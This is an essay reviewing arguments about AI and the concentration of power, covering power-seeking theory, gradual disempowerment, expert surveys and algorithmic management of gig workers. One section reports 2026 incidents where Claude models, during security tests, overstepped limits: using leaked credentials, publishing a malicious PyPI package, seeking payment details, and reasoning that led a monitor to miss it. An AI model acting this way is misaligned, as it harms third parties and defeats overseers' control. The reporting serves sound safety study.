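One objection to the idea that people could gradually lose control is that they will still own the AI and elect the government. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, points out that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to the people who own capital, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. The notes conclude that gradual change would concentrate power in a few people instead of disempowering everyone. They estimate that everyone losing control despite well-aligned AI is roughly a tenth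 as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

This is a good reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it gives most people little reason to feel reassured. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), labor is naturally spread out because nobody can accumulate brains, whereas a few people own most capital, and ownership of AI services is even more concentrated. If a worker who earns $50,000 a year and has $20,000 in shares loses her job, she still owns capital, but at a 5% return it brings her only $1,000 a year.

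Votes offer more hope because everyone has one, and a majority without capital could vote to tax those who own it. That works only while the losers of an election accept the result. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) finds that large-scale automation of labor and rising inequality threaten democracies most, while automated armies and cheaper repression add to the danger. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) also describes how AI could break democratic institutions by radically concentrating the world economy, though he calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

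Even the owners might not be safe, since property is worth something only if others respect it. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, made this point to the interviewer Robert Wiblin by asking how kings who nominally owned everything ended up as figureheads. He thinks a small group who owned a vast machine economy without running it or contributing to it might lose their property in practice. He adds that this is far from certain, partly because keeping people alive would be cheap. The comparison with kings also doesn't show that owners could lose control without noticing, because English kings lost much of their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

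Another objection is that automation has usually made workers richer. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, while AI could eventually do both. If a nurse spends half her day on paperwork and AI takes it over, she can see twice as many patients, and her work is worth more. But if a robot later examines patients just as well for $10 an hour, clinics have no reason to pay her more than that.

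The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh have modeled this process. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* reports that wages in their model can rise forever if automation is slow enough, but collapse if there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do and AI reaches it. In a simplified version by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete. Early wage growth is therefore consistent with both the hopeful forecast and the bleak one.

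### Whether anything could disprove it

It is hard to say what evidence would count against gradual disempowerment if it is compatible with rising wages, economic growth and regular elections. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the related complaint that these scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In them, societies slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people who expect to lose their livelihoods tend to organize. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives.

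Jedlička is right that the scenarios say little about resistance, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and stop the process. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to weaken each attempt. The disagreement is therefore about whether resistance would succeed. Jedlička's historical examples show that people can redirect a technology, but they don't show that people could still do so after employers and armies no longer needed them.

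*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Nobody could confirm that until it was too late to act, but the steps leading up to it are easier to test. For example, if governments that replaced income tax with AI revenue stayed just as responsive to voters for decades, that would be strong evidence against the argument from taxation.

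*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that slow change gives people time to study the problem, so much of the work can wait until the danger is clearer. But waiting is reasonable only if people will still have enough power to act by then, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

### Why an AI system might seek control

According to the same notes, people at the top could also lose control to their AI systems if those systems were misaligned. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who later helped write Claude's constitution, explained in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, why a system might seek control that nobody told it to seek. Whatever its goal, it can usually achieve more with extra money, computing power and influence, and it can achieve very little if someone switches it off. A system that plans ahead and understands its situation could therefore seek control even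 if it didn't value control for its own sake.

Carlsmith estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, including that such systems would be much harder to build safely than unsafely and that people would fail to correct the problem in time. He arrived at about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, and later raised the estimate to more than 10%. Under his argument, some systems could also behave well for practical reasons, because seizing resources is risky and a system with a modest goal may do better by staying within the rules.

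Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this idea into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define the POWER of a state as the average, over many possible goals, of the best value that an agent can attain from that state:

POWER(s) = average over goals of (best value attainable from s)

The full definition also leaves out the value of the current state and adjusts for how much the agent discounts the future.

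Suppose a robot can be off, locked in a room or free in the building. It has one possible outcome when it is off, two to choose from when it is locked in and three when it is free. If each goal gives every outcome a random value between 0 and 1, the best available value averages 1/2 when the robot is off, 2/3 when it is locked in and 3/4 when it is free. With n outcomes, the average is n/(n + 1). A robot with more options has more POWER because it is more likely to find a good one.

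If the six outcomes are all different and the robot can choose its state, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. The robot therefore goes free for half of all goals, enters the room for a third, and switches itself off for a sixth.

POWER is a kind of power-to, so an agent can gain it without anyone else losing anything. Gaining it leads to power-over when other people control the agent's options, for instance by holding the key to the room or the off switch.

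The mathematics has limits. Turner and colleagues show that an action leading to more POWER is not always more likely to be the best one, since it can be a detour. Their main theorem concerns optimal policies, meaning agents that always do whatever is best for their goal, but a trained model may not pursue any single goal consistently. The theorem also counts over a wide range of goals, and developers don't pick goals at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many imperfect decision-makers, if changing their settings can redirect them toward different outcomes. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the prediction to trained models only insofar as they optimize the reward used in training, and researchers have to find out from the models' behavior whether they do.

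### How AI systems exceeded their permissions in 2026

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents. In each, testers asked a Claude model to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. But a configuration error had left it connected, and the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

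Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It needed an email account to publish a software package, and it tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number for the registration. When that failed, it found a free email service and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

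Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic then reran parts of the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in reruns that hinted it had no authorization. An unreleased research model stopped once it realized that its surroundings were real, but it kept going in most reruns. Anthropic now attributes the behavior to recklessness and to reasoning biased toward finishing the task. It found no attempts at concealment, coordination between models, or goals beyond the assigned task.

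These findings support part of Carlsmith's argument. Mythos 5 only had to retrieve some information, but it looked for money, accounts and passwords because they would help. But the testers had asked the models to break into computers, so the incidents are weak evidence about how a model would behave in ordinary work such as bookkeeping. Some of the models tried to stop the task, which is hard to reconcile with a general drive for control. The incidents also don't confirm Turner's theorem, because they involve a few runs of one kind of task rather than a wide range of goals.

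The lack of concealment is only partly reassuring. When questioned afterward, Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answer. A monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation. Overseers can therefore lose control of a system that isn't trying to hide anything. Recklessness becomes more dangerous as institutions hand over more of their work, because the damage depends on what people have put the system in charge of.

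In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behavior outside a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a case, separate from the four incidents, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorized actions. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the four incidents with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff.

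## Whether power explains all these harms

The most ambitious proposal for uniting AI ethics and AI safety holds that the harms in both fields have one source, the power of a few AI companies to make decisions that affect most of humanity without asking anyone. On this view, people can oppose the companies together without agreeing on how capable AI is. Those who think today's models are unreliable imitators of human text can object that the companies are selling defective products to hospitals and police forces, while those who think the models are close to surpassing people can object that the companies are risking everyone's lives. Slowing or stopping the development of more powerful systems and making the companies answer to the public would supposedly address both complaints.

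The claim that power explains all these harms is attractive partly because it treats AI as a choice, since a biased or misaligned system can harm people only if somebody builds it and puts it to use. The claim is also practical, because coalitions can succeed even when their members have different motives. People opposed genetically modified crops over worries about health, ecology or corporate control, and together they kept the crops out of parts of the world.

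### Narrower ways to connect the fields

An earlier paper, Prunkl and Whittlestone's *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), had a more modest aim, mainly to clarify the disagreement. Researchers often divide the subject into "near-term" and "long-term" issues, which mixes up four separate scales: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects fall, how certain they are and how extreme they are. This division makes it easy to overlook cases like fraud-scoring software, which is not advanced but would have long-term effects if it kept a group poor for generations.

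People who disagree about AI's risks can also misread each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on such AI arriving soon. But Prunkl and Whittlestone think some of the disagreement is moral, such as whether to put the people who are worst off today ahead of future generations. Finding a common cause of the harms would not settle that question.

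Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on why it is right. Such an agreement is useful when action is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. For example, someone worried about scams and someone worried about superintelligence could both support rules on publishing research that is easy to misuse. Stix and Maas do not want the two communities to merge. They also warn that such an agreement can break down as AI changes, cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy, or be reduced to a phrase like "responsible AI" that doesn't commit anyone to anything.

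One of their precedents is the group of scientists who opposed missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. The precedent is imperfect because those scientists shared a theory of nuclear deterrence as well as a policy, while ethics and safety researchers share no equivalent theory.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) goes further by connecting the harms themselves. Most writing on extinction concerns what she calls *decisive* risk, in which a single event, such as a superintelligence seizing control, ends or permanently ruins humanity's future. She adds *accumulative* risk, in which smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Her argument challenges views like that of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that Timnit Gebru's concerns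 were not "existentially serious".

Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and criminals can use household devices to attack power grids. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot organize a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

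The scenario includes bias, surveillance and job loss in an argument about catastrophe, but it does not present power as their common cause. In it, a few companies control most AI, but hackers and small laboratories have also gained dangerous abilities. Its weakest claim is that the collapse would be permanent. Critics point out that humanity has survived the collapse of many civilizations. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now much more connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic showed how fast disruption can spread, but most economies recovered.

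For decisive risk, she also recommends centralized international control of advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she instead recommends many separate bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find. Governments could do both, but stopping a few companies would not be enough.

### Power as cause, harm or target

The claim that power links all these harms combines three ideas. Power could be the common cause, if the harms happen because companies are unaccountable. It could be the common harm, if the victims always lose control over their lives or their society. Or it could be the common political target, if restraining the same companies would reduce all the harms, whatever caused them. Four cases help to separate these ideas.

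Suppose a hospital uses a program that decides who needs extra care by predicting what each patient will cost. If doctors used to spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program will give Black patients too little help. Even a hospital run by its own patients could make this mistake, and could fix it by predicting illness instead of cost. Power matters more to how long the mistake lasts, because patients cannot object to a rule they cannot see. These patients mainly lose care rather than control, and restraining the largest AI companies would do little for them, since a small vendor can build such a program.

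In the second case, police arrest an innocent man because face-recognition software matched him to a blurry video. The false match is a technical error, but it leads to an arrest because officers can act on a weak match without checking it. The arrest is an exercise of power-over, so power is both a cause of the harm and the harm itself. Most of that power belongs to the police, so a coalition that wants governments to restrain AI companies would also have to restrain the government.

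The hardest case for the unity claim is a man with little training who uses a chatbot to help make a dangerous virus at home. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, AI can make a malicious person more capable while following his instructions exactly, so this danger does not require misalignment. It comes from the spread of power, as one person gains a power-to that used to require a team of experts. A supporter of the unity claim can reply that an unaccountable company released the chatbot, and that a company that had to pay for the damage might well have been more careful. But a public laboratory or a group of volunteers could create the same danger by releasing a model for anyone to download. And the obvious safeguard, restricting who can use the most capable systems, gives more control to whoever does the restricting, even a regulator.

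The virus's victims lose their lives, which is not the same as losing control. Lazar's broad definition of power-over would cover their deaths, but it would also cover nearly every serious injury, which makes the claim that all AI harms involve power trivial.

In the last case, people lose control of a country's electricity grid to a misaligned AI system. Competition may be part of the cause, because a company that stops to test its system can fall behind. But a careful public laboratory could also train a misaligned system, since nobody has a fully reliable way to prevent misalignment. Slowing the companies down would give researchers more time, but they would still have to do the technical work, whoever was in charge.

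| Case | Does unaccountable power cause it? | Is loss of control the harm? | Would restraining AI companies help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased medical program | Slightly, by letting the error last | Slightly; patients mainly lose care | Rarely, since small vendors can build it |
| Wrongful arrest | Largely, because police can act on a weak match | Yes | Partly, but the police need restraint too |
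| Homemade bioweapon | Partly, but an accountable developer could also enable it | No; people lose their lives | Partly, but restricting access concentrates control |
| Misaligned AI | Partly, because competition rewards haste | Yes | Partly, by allowing time for technical work |

Power works best as a common political target, though only for some policies. For example, members of the coalition would work together on holding companies liable for damage, but might disagree about who should have access to the most capable models. This approach is close to what Stix and Maas proposed, and it does not require that power cause any of the harms.

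### Whether the claim can be tested

To show that power explains a harm, a researcher would need evidence that the harm shrinks when the same technology is controlled by people who answer to those it affects. Showing that the harm would not happen if nobody built AI is not enough, because it would not happen without chips or electricity either. For example, some police forces might require independent evidence before officers act on a face-recognition match, while others use the same software with no such rule. If power explains wrongful arrests, the forces with the rule should make fewer of them. A similar comparison of hospitals might find that outside oversight makes little difference until someone notices that cost is a bad measure of how much care patients need.

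Without predictions like these, the concept of power is too broad to be much use. Its defenders could blame power both when a few companies control AI and when too many people can use AI to cause harm.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that concentrated influence alone does not show that a catastrophe will follow. An argument for that conclusion must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. A company that sold 90% of the world's AI services might still lose in court or have to obey a regulator. Wide access can also be unsafe, and misalignment, misuse and careless organizations may have different causes and need different safeguards. These logical points do not rule out that concentration is very dangerous. *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes an explanation for one route by describing how a leader could stop needing soldiers and officials,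 but there is no comparable account of how a biased hospital program leads to a coup.

### Uniting the fields around harm instead

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose uniting the two areas of research without relying on power as the common variable. They would count as AI safety any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI. Many safety researchers define their field similarly, but in practice they often reserve the name for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause, or treat safety as a branch of engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the field's boundary matters because it affects whose work researchers read and whom governments treat as experts.

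All four cases, including the bioweapon, easily fit this definition. Private concentration of power is just one topic in the field, alongside bias, misinformation and surveillance. The drawback is that harms can fit the definition without sharing a cause, so it gives no reason to expect evidence about one harm to help with another.

The definition also leaves part of the critical scholars' complaint unanswered. The welfare agency could say that its fraud software prevents harm to taxpayers, just as it could call the software fair. And if harm means injury, a ruler with an obedient AI army harms nobody until he uses it, although in Pettit's sense he already dominates everyone. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would probably count that domination as a harm, since they include concentrated power in the field, but they would then need a theory of power to say when domination occurs.

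### How experts rate the concentration of power

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and could change their own. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, such as irreversible authoritarian rule.

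| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Power centralization had an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, almost level with the three highest risks at 3.49. Of all the experts, 23.5% included it among the three risks that concerned them most, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. The order in the table is not reliable, because the 95% interval for power centralization, about 12% to 25%, contains all the other estimates in its column. The estimate for power centralization also falls slightly less with safeguards than any other. One expert's explanation was that the organizations developing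 AI are often the ones best placed to capture its benefits.

It is unclear what the experts were rating, though. Saeri and colleagues defined power centralization to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert worried about a coup and one worried about billionaires would have rated the same item. One expert justified a rating by citing the ten largest companies' share of the American stock market, and another cited the losses investors might suffer if bigger companies squeezed out their start-ups. Only about 80 of the experts rated this risk's severity, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities of disaster than people with a record of accurate forecasts. The survey is therefore good evidence that many specialists take concentrated power seriously, but weak evidence that they expect a few people to seize control.

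The responsibility ratings give the unity claim more support, because they suggest a common political target. For nearly all 24 risks, the experts held developers of general-purpose AI highly or primarily responsible for addressing the problem, and they usually gave governments and regulators a similar rating. But responsibility here included the ability and the duty to fix a problem, so the ratings do not show that the developers' power causes it. One expert thought users should bear more of the blame for discrimination, and compared AI developers to knife makers who would sell blunt knives if they had to answer for every stabbing.

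### Where evidence could settle the matter

Evidence may help resolve some of this dispute. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On extinction and jobs, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs, and seldom disagreed about current facts. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments about AI companions. The guests were not a sample of ethics and safety researchers, but the claim that power explains all these harms also depends heavily on beliefs about causes.

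The power explanation implies, for instance, that AI at work reduces employees' leverage, and that what happens in a warehouse today is an early form of what a ruler could later do to a whole population. A skeptic would expect most workers to move into jobs where employers still need them. Surveillance would connect everyday injustice to the danger of a coup if it made rulers measurably harder to remove. The connection would be much weaker if surveillance affected only the people under investigation. The case for treating a few companies as the main opponent depends on whether control of AI markets and *compute* (the chips and data centers used to train and run models) is concentrating, and whether spreading that control would protect more people than it endangered. Even highly concentrated control would be less dangerous if unions or the companies' own employees could still force the people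 in charge to change course. To answer any of these questions, researchers need a way to measure who has gained control and who has lost it.

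## Whether AI at work weakens workers' leverage

If power explains the harms of AI, employers who adopt AI should need each worker's consent less, and workers should get less for their work. A good place to check is *algorithmic management*, software that assigns, monitors, pays, rates or dismisses workers. Ride-hailing apps have relied on it for more than a decade, and some of their drivers have obtained records of every trip.

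Such software can reduce workers' leverage by giving the employer more information. Suppose a platform needs three drivers for identical trips, and the least they would accept is £8, £10 and £12 respectively. If the platform can't tell them apart, it has to offer all three £12, for a total of £36. If it has learned from their past choices what each will accept, it can pay each driver that amount, for a total of £30. The first two drivers lose a combined £6, although neither their work nor their alternatives have changed. Kala (2025) compares this to a seller charging each customer the most they would pay, and notes that platforms collect the necessary data whenever a worker logs in, waits, or turns down a job.

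Software also reduces workers' leverage when it makes them easier to replace. AI may do the job itself, or an app may let a newcomer do it. A taxi firm once lost useful knowledge when a driver who knew the city left, but with navigation software a newcomer can take over the same day.

The last way AI can weaken workers' leverage is by making it harder for them to compare terms and organize. If everyone in a warehouse earns £13 an hour and the company cuts it to £12, they all have the same grievance on the same day. If pay varies by person and by task, nobody can be sure there was a cut.

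### How Uber sets a driver's pay

When Uber started in Britain, a fare depended on distance and time, and the company kept a fixed share of it, first 20% and later 25%. At 25%, the driver got £15 from a £20 fare, and if Uber raised the fare, the driver's pay rose too. In early 2023 Uber introduced *dynamic pricing* in London, and later in the rest of the country. It now calculates the fare and the driver's pay separately, using the route, the time, the chance that someone will cancel, and other factors it doesn't disclose. The driver might now get £11 from a £20 fare, or £21 if Uber is willing to lose money on the trip.

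Drivers see what Uber offers them but not what the passenger pays, and Uber forbids them to ask. Since around the end of 2024, Uber has shown them its average share for the week, but not its share of each fare. Its chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the aim was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", with the offer based partly on drivers' preferences and behavior.

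The legal scholar Veena Dubal calls the general practice *algorithmic wage discrimination*. Dubal (2023) argues in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* that data collection at work is undermining workers' chance of economic stability. *The House Always Wins*, her shorter essay for the LPE Project, describes people with the same skill doing the same work for the same company at the same time, but for different hourly pay. The American radio station WFDD (2023) reported a test in which two brothers opened their Uber apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, with slightly better pay for one of them.

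The brothers could only guess at the reason. Uber might have predicted that one of them would accept less, or it might have been testing prices at random. The chief executive's remark shows that Uber tailors its offers, but not that it looks for the lowest pay each driver will accept.

### What drivers' own records show

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed independent study of Uber's pay in Britain. With help from Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, 258 drivers used their right under data protection law to get a copy of the records Uber held on them. They shared data on more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

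| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's revenue per driver hour on a trip, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The hourly pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation but before deducting fuel, insurance and other costs. The last row instead compares longer periods, and part of its increase may be inflation.

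Pay fell by about 14% if waiting counts as work, but by only 3% if it doesn't. This implies that roughly four fifths of the fall came from drivers spending more time waiting. That fits the replacement explanation better than the idea that Uber lowered each driver's pay to the minimum they would accept. Uber doesn't pay for waiting, so extra drivers cost it very little, and a driver who rejects a poor offer expects someone else to take it. Drivers told Binns and colleagues that Uber had recruited too many people, which a company could do without any AI.

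Uber has said that its share of fares has remained stable. Its mean share per trip has, but the trips it profits from have changed. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, for example, its mean share is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34%. Binns and colleagues found that Uber did take a larger share of more expensive fares.

Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The 21 whose earnings rose tended to accept more of the trips they were offered. If Uber mainly paid drivers less because they were willing to accept trips, one would expect the opposite. But the difference was small, and drivers who accept more trips also spend less time waiting, which could itself raise their hourly earnings.

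Drivers who joined after the change earned more per hour than those already there. In *Forced volatility* (2026), a small study of riders for fast-delivery apps, some riders suspected that new recruits start on better pay, which then declines. An interviewee in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of Indian gig work, said that workers often make the same complaint. Platforms might be paying newcomers well until they depend on the app, as Couldry and Mejias's theory of data colonialism would predict. But newcomers might instead be working at busier times, and none of these studies rules that out.

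Binns and colleagues also tested whether experience still helped drivers predict their pay. They trained simple statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another year. Models trained on 2022 data failed completely on 2023 data, which suggests that what drivers had learned was suddenly useless. But a model trained on 2017 data did fairly well on 2023 data, so the method or changes in Uber's records probably caused part of the failure. Models trained on 2023 data predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers may be able to learn the new system.

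The study had no comparison group. Passenger demand and the number of drivers changed over the same period, and Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing. The drivers were also volunteers, and people with grievances may be more likely to ask for their data. The study is good evidence that these drivers' position got worse, but weaker evidence that the pricing software caused this.

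### Ordinary workplaces

Most people don't work through an app, but their managers may use similar tools. In 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, reported on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers. In the United States, 90% said their firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan.

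These rates are high because the definition is broad enough to include scheduling software and tools that don't use AI. Only 14% of firms used software to penalize poor performance. Among managers who used the tools, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. The survey shows that employers can watch and direct workers closely, but it did not measure whether workers lost pay or became less able to refuse instructions.

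Workers' leverage also depends on being able to get a job elsewhere. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million job applications screened by a single vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than chance would produce. The right to quit and apply elsewhere is worth much less to these people. But the other 96% passed at least one screening, so shared algorithms seem to seriously harm a few people without weakening most workers' position.

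Unions can sometimes get information that individuals can't. According to Fordham Law News, for example, IBM agreed to tell a union in Japan which 40 categories of data its AI uses to help evaluate staff.

### When AI helps workers

Some evidence points the other way. In 2023 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer support agents, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% for novices and less skilled agents, but had little effect on the most experienced. Agents who had two months' experience and used the assistant did as well as agents who had more than six months' experience and worked without it.

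This is good for novices, who can do better work and may find it easier to get a job. But it also lets an employer who loses an experienced agent replace her in two months instead of six. The same tool can therefore increase a worker's output and reduce her leverage. Her pay then depends on how many other people can do the job with the tool's help.

Flexible hours raise a similar problem. A 2019 study by Keith Chen and colleagues, some of whom had worked for Uber, estimated that American drivers gained more than twice as much from working for Uber as they would have under less flexible arrangements. Their data predate the recent changes in pay. A driver who looks after a sick parent may be much better off with Uber than with a fixed shift, but that also makes it harder for her to leave if Uber cuts her pay.

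Companies don't always benefit from secrecy, either. Lyft, Uber's main American rival, began telling drivers what share of passengers' payments they received, and guaranteed them at least 70%. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) found that weekly driving hours rose by 41.7% among drivers who had sometimes earned less than 70%. The results imply a rise of about 31% among drivers who had always earned more than 70%. Those drivers gained no money from the guarantee, so they were probably responding to better information or greater certainty. Giving drivers more information can therefore help both the company and its drivers, though if everyone drives more, they may all spend longer waiting for passengers.

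Evidence on wages across the whole economy is less encouraging. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compares occupations where people use AI heavily with those where they use it less, covering 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth in the heavy-use occupations fell by 6.7% relative to the others, with no detectable loss of jobs. It fell by 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and did not change significantly for top earners. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, conclude that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay.

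That is what one would expect if workers had lost leverage, but there are other explanations. Low-paid service workers got unusually large raises after the pandemic, so their pay growth might have slowed even without AI. An occupation's average pay can also fall because its mix of workers changes. To show a loss of leverage, a study would need evidence that the same workers produced more but could no longer bargain for a share of the gains.

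### Whether jobs are disappearing

A worker whom AI replaces entirely loses all leverage over that employer. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American groups that study work, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if those jobs had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. A little over half of the shortfall therefore comes from expected growth that did not happen.

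Most of the missing workers were never hired. Fewer vacancies also affect people who still have jobs, because they are less likely to get a better offer they can use to ask for a raise. But AI is only one possible cause. Others are higher interest rates and companies' unusually heavy hiring during the pandemic. The estimate also assumes that earlier growth would have continued. The trend may be changing. Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026) notes that about 70,000 of the 165,000 jobs added in October were in professional and business services, but one month is weak evidence of a change.

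Studies of new graduates have found different effects. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a U.S. Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates in the fields most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13% less, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. Both results can be right, because Fairlie and Wu looked at all recent graduates, and a programmer who takes a job in a café doesn't count as unemployed.

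Employers report more hiring than these worries suggest. Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,500 executives. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% said they increased entry-level hiring in 2025, and 13% said they reduced it. But these figures count companies instead of jobs, so one large employer's cuts could outweigh small increases at many others.

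Call centers offer a clearer case, because chatbots do much the same work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) reports that worldwide employment in them is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell from a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. In middle-income countries, call centers stalled or shrank after ChatGPT appeared, while other white-collar work kept growing. But the outsourcing industry in the Philippines, which employs about 1.9 million people, is still expanding, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

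Skeptics of the power explanation expect displaced workers to find other employers that need them. Revelio Labs' data on middle-income countries partly supports this. Employers still needed the call center workers who changed jobs, but most of these workers were in a weaker position than before. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success (helping clients use a product), or software and data, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half took other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

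### The EU's new rules

The European Union has tried to restore some of this leverage by law. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps. In October 2024, member states adopted the Platform Work Directive with no votes against, according to the blog post *Zero for 27* (2026). If a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that workers also get the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review important decisions, and to contest decisions about their working conditions.

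Each country had to write these rules into its own law by December 2, 2026. Only four of the 27 did (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by December 1, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), and *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) also lists Lithuania. About half of the other countries were debating laws, and France was still drafting one. Countries that missed the deadline risk fines. In the meantime, their workers generally can't use the directive against a private company in court.

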